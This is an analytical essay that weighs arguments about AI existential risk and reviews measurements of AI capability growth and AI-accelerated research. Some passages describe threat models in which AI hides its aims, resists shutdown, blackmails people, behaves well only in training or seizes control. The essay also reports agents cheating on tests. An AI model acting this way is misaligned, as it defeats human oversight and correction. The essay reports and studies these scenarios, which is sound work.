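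Yudkowsky and Soares ask how many things must go right for humanity to survive, whereas Carlsmith asked how many must go wrong for it to lose control. They argue that very few of the goals a training process might produce would lead a superintelligence to keep people alive and free, so developers who cannot precisely control which goals it learns will almost certainly give it the wrong ones. They cite human evolution as evidence that a selection process can produce goals other than the one it selects for. Evolution favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced people who use contraception and enjoy artificial sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares also think developers will get only one attempt, because a superintelligence that has escaped control will not let anyone correct the mistake.

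The point about a single attempt adds to Carlsmith's argument. He gave weight to warnings and corrections, which help only if failures come while people can still contain them. An AI system that gained abilities quickly, or hid its aims until it could win, would give people much less to learn from.

Their confidence is harder to justify. Even if someone has already built the superintelligence, so that only the last four premises are in doubt, a 95% chance of disaster requires nearly 99% confidence in each of them. The argument that few goals are safe also depends on how training selects among goals. Training on human writing and human approval may make recognisably human aims far more common than a count of all possible goals would suggest. Evolution is an imperfect comparison too, because nobody was steering it. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did nothing to shape the emergence of humans,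 whereas people control much of how they build AI. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that controlling the training process is not the same as controlling the goals it produces. On present knowledge they are right, which makes bad goals a serious possibility but not a near certainty.

### Whether machines will far surpass people and pursue goals

Price's critics called "intelligence" too vague. A sharper version of their objection, which applies to the first premise, is that learning, reasoning, language and creativity might not add up to one quantity that can keep rising. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes this objection and gives two answers. The first is Bostrom's observation that a machine with ordinary human thoughts could still be superintelligent if it had them a trillion times faster. The second is that the danger may not require superintelligence, since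 millions of AI systems at roughly human level could also defeat humanity if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

MIRI adds that AI has rarely stayed at the human level for long. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match of the board game Go against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it may be a poor guide to politics or biology. The philosopher David Thorstad is a leading sceptic of a separate, disputed claim that AI would improve itself fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

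One objection to the second premise is that software does not want anything. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers used to find this persuasive. Gowers (2026) recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that it was his main argument in a long conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025. He now counts his old arguments among the "layer-1" objections, which come to mind first and already have standard replies.

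The reply here depends on what "want" means. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, quotes Gowers's definition of it as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", as when people say that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in. Gowers puts the chance that AI has wants in this sense at "basically 100%". An incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents facing impossible test tasks kept looking for ways to cheat, helped persuade him. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues note that at least one member of their group goes further and believes that current language models literally have beliefs and desires.

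Gowers splits the risk of extinction into three probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(W) × P(K given W) × P(A given W and K)

Here W means that AI has wants, K that it wants to kill everyone, and A that it is able to. His definition makes the first probability close to 1, but it makes the second harder to establish. A chess program that plays to win meets the definition, yet it will never plan anything outside the game. The argument requires systems that hold goals for long periods and across many situations, and that care enough about the results to act against people.

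Many sceptics think systems of that kind are unlikely. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answers the question in its title with "nothing much". The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the wish to dominate comes from natural selection and has nothing to do with intelligence itself. Instrumental convergence is a good reply to this argument, because power would be useful to the cancer-drug system even if it had no inborn desire for it. Pinker has since returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

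This argument is a less complete reply to AI Impacts, which distinguishes between stronger and weaker kinds of goal-directed behaviour. An agent that always picks whatever action best serves a single goal would have reason to control everything that could affect that goal. Weaker kinds of goal-directed behaviour need not lead an agent to seek so much control. Most people want a tidy house without wanting to control the street to keep it tidy, and an AI system could have many mild preferences of that sort. Commercial pressure may still lead developers to build more strongly goal-directed agents, since a company will pay more for an agent that keeps working through obstacles until the job is done.

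### Whether the goals would be bad

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality: Can we have it both ways?* (2022) that the case that AI is an existential risk is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the claim that AI will surpass people at everything and escape their control, the word means general intelligence, which includes the human ability to reflect on goals and ask whether they are worth pursuing. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end.

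Müller and Cannon think at least one of the argument's premises is false if "intelligence" means the same thing throughout. A machine with only instrumental intelligence would lack something that people have, so it would not surpass them at everything. If the machine had general intelligence instead, it could question its goals and might not keep a foolish one.

Müller and Cannon have found a real ambiguity in the argument, but its proponents can remove it by using the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout. To take control, a system needs to be better than people at planning, science, persuasion and strategy, but not at moral reflection. Carlsmith mostly avoids the ambiguity by defining his systems by the tasks they perform. A system able to reflect on its goals might still keep them, because it could understand a moral argument without being motivated by it. As Carlsmith notes, strategic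 and intelligent people have committed many of history's atrocities. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore weakens loose versions of the argument more than careful ones.

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023), offers a more practical reason for optimism. A language agent is a program that calls on a language model repeatedly to make and revise plans, and stores its goals and memories as ordinary text. Its owner can write the goal in English, so nobody has to invent a numerical reward that captures it exactly. The language model also encodes a good deal of common sense, including that killing a patient does not count as relieving the patient's pain. And because the agent writes down its plans, people can read them and step in.

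This was a reasonable response to older arguments, which often imagined a machine that took a badly worded order literally. But the written goal may not determine the agent's behaviour. If developers reward an agent for finished tasks, it may learn reward hacking even though its instructions stay the same. A written plan is useful evidence only if the agent acts on it and the plan omits nothing important. Goldstein later co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, which treats alignment as a serious difficulty.

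### How strong the pull towards power is

A simple calculation shows why many people find instrumental convergence convincing. Suppose a system can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among nine others. If its goal is picked at random, so that each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, staying on is the better choice 90% of the time. If staying on makes n outcomes available, it is the better choice n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 99% when n is 99. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this type for idealised agents.

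The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the idea using decision theory in his paper *Instrumental Divergence*. He too supposed that an agent's desires were chosen at random, and asked which actions would then be more likely to be rational. He found that such an agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more options later. But he concluded that these tendencies support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

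The gap between the two results depends partly on how people interpret them. Staying on takes much less power than conquering the world. A system that needs computing time can usually buy it or ask for it, and if it tried to seize it and failed, it could lose everything. For most goals, then, it might make sense to seek only a little power. That changes if the system could win easily and without risk, because it would then benefit less from cooperating. The fourth premise is therefore much more plausible when the fifth is true. Cappelen and colleagues make a related point in reply to their critics, doubting that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than humans.

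The assumption of random goals is also unrealistic, and correcting it could raise or lower the estimate. Developers might train systems to accept shutdown, which would make resistance much rarer than the calculation implies. They might also train systems to finish long, difficult projects, for which money and influence are repeatedly useful. Weak biases could matter if companies run many millions of agents and only a few need to act on them, but people would then probably see many clumsy attempts before a successful one.

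### Whether the more capable side would win

In a common version of the fifth premise, a superintelligence would dominate people just as people dominate chimpanzees. Carlsmith calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Much of human power also comes from accumulated culture and technology, and a single uneducated person in the wild might do worse than a chimpanzee.

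Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a more precise objection. He argues that what an agent can do depends on its knowledge and its access to the world as well as its intelligence, and that new knowledge often requires experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. He models research as choosing which ideas to test. An agent picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random, and a fraction r of the ideas would work. Its chance of choosing a productive idea is then

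π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r

If almost no ideas work, r is close to zero and the chance is close to β. A perfect chooser, with β = 1, can therefore make progress at most ten times as fast as an agent with β = 0.1, however hard the problem. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser took about 9 units of time to finish its research in a digital setting, but 902 units in a physical setting where each test took 100 times as long. In the digital setting, requiring permission for some steps cut a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

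These results are a good argument against stories in which a machine invents decisive new weapons within days of being switched on. They are less reassuring about loss of control in general. The limit of ten follows from the numbers Luuk gave the two agents and from treating intelligence as skill at choosing from a list of ideas. A real superintelligence might think of ideas that no person would have listed, or design faster experiments. Luuk accepts that the protection is weaker in purely digital work, and that an agent needs no new discoveries if it can access something dangerous that already exists.

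In Carlsmith's account, a system could pay people to work for it, persuade or blackmail them, spread copies of itself and influence politics. Much of this could happen through ordinary trade, and none of it depends on speed or new weapons. People would have advantages too, such as buildings, roads and machines designed for human use. The fifth premise is most convincing for a system that people have already given wide access to money and infrastructure, and companies have commercial reasons to give that access.

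### What reasoning can settle without data

Some questions about superintelligence can be answered without experiments. The chess example shows that skill does not logically imply good aims, and the shutdown calculation shows what follows if goals are random. Reasoning can also expose a hidden assumption, as Müller and Cannon did with the word "intelligence". But it cannot establish how often deep learning produces systems with lasting goals of their own. Theoretical arguments on the optimistic side have the same limitation. Gallow's result, for example, concerns agents with random desires, which nobody is building.

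Researchers can, however, use theory to decide which observations matter. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as a set of claims. One of these, which he did not list separately, is that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test this claim. A system that cannot tell training from use cannot deliberately behave well in training and badly afterwards, so a negative result would remove one of the most worrying routes to disaster.

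Carlsmith gave two reasons to distrust even careful reasoning on this subject, including his own. Detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered, and most of the people he talked to about AI risk were already worried about it. Both are good reasons to want evidence that does not depend on anyone's judgement of what sounds plausible, though neither refutes a premise of the argument.

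### Four ways the argument could fail

Cappelen and colleagues reduce the argument to two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways either premise could turn out false, which they call "survival stories". They define destruction as extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years.

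| Story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | Recent progress, and the talent and money behind it | Very little |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each country and company gains by carrying on | Using AI accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | The systems' goals prevent them from destroying humanity | Competition for resources, and people's own plans to control AI | Giving AI systems reasons to live alongside people |
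| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards | Preventing accidents and monitoring systems closely |

The critics' arguments discussed above fit into this scheme. Doubts about whether intelligence can keep rising support the technical plateau story. Gallow's work and the case for language agents support the alignment story, while Luuk's limits on access and permission are a form of oversight. The stories can interfere with one another. If plans to control AI give it a reason to oppose people, as Cappelen and colleagues suggest, stricter oversight could make alignment harder.

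Oversight is especially demanding because it would have to last so long. If safeguards had a one in a thousand chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of such a failure within a thousand years would be about 63%. A ban has the same problem, since it would have to last just as long, and it could also be hard to define. If it covered only AI above a certain level, the boundary would be unclear, and if it covered all machine learning, people would have to give up a great deal of useful technology.

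Humanity needs only one of the four stories to come true, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

As in Carlsmith's calculation, each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance gets a risk of about 6%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out any significant risk. Optimists need less confidence than this argument suggests, because 68% confidence in each story is enough to bring the risk down to 1%.

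That level of confidence is harder to justify if the earlier safeguards have failed. With no technical plateau and no ban, companies could build extremely powerful AI and would probably be racing to do so, which would make both alignment and oversight harder. Someone who gives alignment or oversight a 68% chance of success today should give it a lower chance in that situation, which raises the total risk above 1%.

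## Measurements of progress in deep learning and of AI that speeds up AI research

Measurements can test a technical plateau more directly than the other three survival stories. If AI were about to stop improving, most of the argument about superintelligence would lose its urgency.

The argument from rapid progress is that AI is still improving, and the trend gives no reason to expect it to stop at the human level. Neural networks have become steadily more capable as developers have given them more computing power and found better ways to train them, and companies are still doing both. Methods for controlling AI are improving more slowly, so systems beyond human level may arrive before anyone can make them safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers could fit a century of technological progress into a few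 years, leaving governments little time for hard decisions of any kind.

### Computing power and better methods

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it by multiplying the model's number of weights by the amount of training text and then by about six, or from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, calculated that compute for frontier models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. At that rate, compute increases by a factor of about 1,000 to 3,000 in five years.

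A training method that halves the operations needed for a given result helps as much as doubling the number of chips, so developers call such improvements "compute multipliers". Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a company uses four times as much compute as last year, with methods three times as efficient, its effective compute is twelve times as large.

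Compute is an input, so its growth does not measure how much more a model can do. Nobody can quadruple spending, electricity and chip production every year for long, so progress that depended on compute alone would slow when money, electricity or chips ran short.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of what models can do is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

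METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, normally six times each, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and k about 0.6, so the curve gives it a 40% chance on a task that takes a person 24 hours.

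METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish several times faster. The human times come from people new to the project, and a regular employee would often be quicker. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a program that can check the answer.

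In early 2023 GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for later models, including the much shorter tasks that they complete 80% of the time:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
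| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Growth has been faster than some experts expected. In January 2026 the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026) acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this guess already looked much too low.

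### Extending the line

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. If a trend continues from the April 2026 time horizon of 17.4 hours, the time needed to reach a target horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, log₂(target/17.4). A working month of 170 hours is 3.3 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 6.8.

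| Trend used | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | December 2027 |

The starting point is uncertain too. Its 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of almost three doublings, or nearly a year of growth on the middle trend.

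The trend has held up well to re-analysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while the next tenfold rise, to 5 hours, is much harder. The best models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the trend probably exaggerates their progress in those years. This doesn't explain the rise from 5 hours to 17 in the five months after November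 2025, which was well above that range.

By mid-2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and for most of the tasks over 8 hours it had estimates instead of timed human attempts. Cheating also made the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimated horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

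In November it introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this progress is also becoming harder to measure. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models do worse where success depends on judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

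That weakness matters for the extrapolation because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. If much of the trend comes from that kind of training, it could continue for years on checkable tasks without carrying over to work such as choosing a research direction.

### Tasks in real offices

Companies have begun to publish figures on how well agents do the companies' everyday work, and the results are much weaker. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's chart. For a frontier model in September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The estimate from OpenAI's own work was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter.

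The two numbers measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas an agent inside OpenAI may fail because nobody told it something that everyone on the team knows, or because the task was impossible. To accelerate AI research, AI would have to speed up the real work, so the lower figure is more relevant to whether it can.

Progress looks faster at a lower standard of reliability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to these four figures suggests that the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes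 to 16. This calculation is rough, but it helps explain why Naam sees slow progress where others see an explosion. Agents can now attempt much longer jobs, but people still have to check nearly all their work.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* on a similar trial that Epoch AI ran on its own office work. It tested six models, including the two with the highest overall benchmark scores, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

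### Science and software security

AI has also advanced outside METR's tasks. In early 2023 the best models did little better than guessing on science questions that demand careful reasoning. Two years later the best models outscored experts with doctorates, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes similar progress on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in real software within a few weeks, and the slow part of the work is now fixing flaws rather than finding them.

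Reproducing a paper is a much smaller achievement than making a discovery, and a count of flaws found leaves out the failed attempts. Most of this work is also easy to check. A program can mark a thousand wrong answers at almost no cost, but a company would go bankrupt long before it had tried a thousand bad business strategies.

### When AI builds itself

An intelligence explosion would depend largely on how much AI contributes to making better AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported for Anthropic that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. They also reported that the typical engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

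These figures measure activity rather than useful output. A line of code can be redundant or wrong, and engineers who no longer have to type will naturally produce more lines. Anthropic accepts this criticism and says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent said AI let them produce four times as much, which the company also thought was too high.

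Even a true eightfold gain in coding would speed up research by much less. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up as

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets. If coding took up 40% of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, research as a whole would go about 1.5 times as fast. Infinitely fast coding would raise that only to 1.7. Anthropic has already run into the effect, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

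Some of its other evidence is closer to actual research. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. However, people had already chosen the goal and how to score it, and working toward a set goal is the easier half of research.

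Anthropic also tested a harder skill, choosing the next step in research. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful turn, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time in April, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

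Anthropic has an obvious interest in the subject, and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published these claims (Fortune, 2026). But in the same document it warns that people could lose control of self-improving AI, and Scientific American led its coverage with the company's wish for an option to slow down or pause. Naam complains that Anthropic has published less detailed data than OpenAI, so outsiders have had to take more on trust.

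OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a similar account. It says that the company has built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also says that people still set the priorities, and that research as a whole will probably speed up less than the counts of code and experiments do.

### An outside estimate of the acceleration

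The most direct measurement comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing researchers and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR used a single score that combines many benchmarks, and found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

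Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The score covers well-specified tasks, which limits what it can show. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the reasoning.

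Still, the result surprised several people. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires far more than doubling research labour. Progress comes from compute as well as better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research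 also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten times as much labour.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Controlled trials avoid that problem. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 while making a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight. That is a 1.8-fold gain from a few months of model progress, though on a single task of the kind that suits AI best.

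### A model of the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good expected each generation of machines to design a better one. For this to produce an intelligence explosion, each generation must also arrive sooner than the last. Better AI speeds up progress by adding research effort, but progress slows as the remaining ideas get harder to find. A simple model shows how these two effects compete.

Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. Suppose that AI does all the work and the number of chips stays fixed. Then

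percentage growth rate of A = c × A^(L − B)

where c is a constant. L is the return to research effort: if L is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of discovery. B is the rate at which ideas get harder to find: if B is 1, each doubling of A makes the next one require twice as much work.

Take L = 1.2 and B = 1, with a first doubling that lasts six months. Once A has doubled, its growth rate is 2^0.2, or 1.15, times as high, so the second doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the first. The third takes 0.87 times as long as the second, and so on. The total time for all the doublings is

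6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 46 months

With L = 0.8, the effect reverses and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before.

| | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 21 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| First ten doublings together | 10 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |
| Infinitely many doublings | Never complete | Never complete | 46 months |

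No real quantity doubles infinitely often, so the model must stop being true by the end of the 46 months. Long before then, some experiment would take longer than the time left, or the software would be as efficient as the chips allow. The early rows are more informative. Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. Even in the slow case, with L at 0.8, they take only a decade, which would still be very fast compared with other technologies.

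### What the real values might be

Nobody knows the values of L and B for frontier AI. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated the returns to research for older kinds of software, and their estimates fall on both sides of the dividing line, with a leading chess program somewhat below it. The estimates have wide margins of error, and small differences in them matter a great deal.

METR's finding at Anthropic does not settle the matter either. While AI is taking over research from people, machines add to the human workforce and total effort rises quickly, so progress would speed up for a time even if L were well below B. The sign of L − B determines whether the acceleration continues only once AI does nearly all the work. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

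Hardware is the most likely limit on this acceleration. The model treats researchers as the only scarce input, whereas Cotra's calculation gives equal weight to compute for experiments. On her assumption, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips raises the pace by a factor of 1.41 instead of 2. That would cut a return of 1.2 to 0.6, and each doubling would then take 1.3 times as long as the last. The true effect is probably smaller, because more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. Companies can buy more chips too, but factories and power stations take years to build, even with advice from advanced AI.

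The bottleneck that Luuk found in physical research gives less protection in AI research, which consists mostly of running programs. He accepts that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work.

### Thorstad, LeCun and Newport

David Thorstad makes the fullest philosophical case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that supporters of the hypothesis make an extraordinary claim about growth, which needs strong evidence, and that the evidence points the other way. Ideas get harder to find in most fields. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. One slow step can hold up a whole process, and every technology eventually meets physical limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains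 in performance, as in chess.

The chip example is strong evidence that B is well above zero. But chips kept improving exponentially for decades because the industry kept hiring researchers, and the dispute is about what happens when the new researchers are programs that anyone can copy. The point about chess depends on the scale. Players' ratings rose steadily, but every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise can mean a very large change in who wins. Thorstad's argument is a stronger case against confident predictions of an intelligence explosion than against the possibility of one. METR's measurements since he wrote have made at least a temporary acceleration hard to dismiss.

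Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doubts the method instead. He thinks systems trained mainly to predict text cannot learn how the physical world works or plan reliably within it. One of his arguments is that if a model has a chance e of going wrong at each step and cannot recover, its chance of completing n steps correctly is (1 − e)^n. If each step is 95% reliable, the chance of completing twenty correctly is 36%, according to Metavert.

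However, models do recover from errors, and the formula does not apply to an agent that runs its code, sees an error message and tries again. The failures in METR's data also do not look like random slips, which would have produced mixed results on nearly every task. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This gives LeCun's broader case a little support, since it suggests that the model could not do some kinds of work however often it tried. He does expect machines to surpass people eventually by other methods, so his objection would delay the problem of control without removing it.

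The computer scientist Cal Newport is more dismissive. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that larger language models will not be enough. He regards recursive self-improvement as an old science-fiction idea that lets companies avoid the technical details. He thinks the real danger is that people who believe in superintelligence run reckless experiments to try to build it.

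One of Newport's readers replied that the essay might have sounded more reasonable in 2024. Another pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language. The best models scored no more than 2% on it early in 2026 but had solved it by September. Newport is right that no one has a design for a superintelligence, but deep learning regularly produces abilities that its developers did not plan. For example, no one wrote out the rules by which Claude produces most of Anthropic's code. Newport also dismisses self-improvement too quickly as a rhetorical device, since outsiders have now measured part of it. His warning about recklessness doesn't depend on these points.

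### Capability and danger

These measurements cover only capability, one of the three requirements for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues listed. The other two, propensity and access, need other evidence. The measurements don't record a model's goals, and a system that could do a year's work in an afternoon might still do what its owners wanted.

After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR thought that the model's limited abilities did more than its alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. That safeguard weakens as models become more capable, with every doubling of the time horizon.

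Faster research could also strengthen safety work. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time and cost about $18,000. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic also sees a danger in relying on such help, because small faults in today's models could compound as each generation builds the next.

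Testing may not speed up as much as AI development. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon when it already has suitable tasks, and its study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. By the tenth doubling in the faster version of the growth model, the software would double again before an eleven-week study was finished.

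## Tests of how general machine intelligence is

METR's time horizons cover only a few technical fields. To judge how near superintelligence is, researchers also need to know how broad a model's abilities are. The Leverhulme Centre has worked on this question for years, using methods from the study of animals and from human mental testing.

### What a high score can hide

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. A model that scores 90% can do most of those tasks, but it may still lack the general ability that the benchmark's makers wanted to measure.

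One reason is contamination. If the questions, or close copies, appeared in the training text, a model may remember the answers instead of working them out. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated thousands of benchmark questions for the abilities they demand. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, correctly answered 98% of their questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute such near-perfect SAT scores to contamination in the version published in *Nature*.

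A benchmark may also sample an ability too narrowly, or test a different one. MedCalcBench is meant to measure medical calculation, but success depends mostly on picking out the right details from the information supplied. Zhou and colleagues checked 20 benchmarks and found none that both covered a wide range of difficulty in the ability it was meant to test and demanded little of anything else.

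Average scores also cause confusion. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on questions from an American mathematics competition, but that figure does not show whether it failed on the hardest fifth or on scattered easy ones. Test-makers can also lower an average without testing any new ability. If they combine ten simple sums into one question, the small chance of error on each sum adds up, as in LeCun's argument about long tasks.

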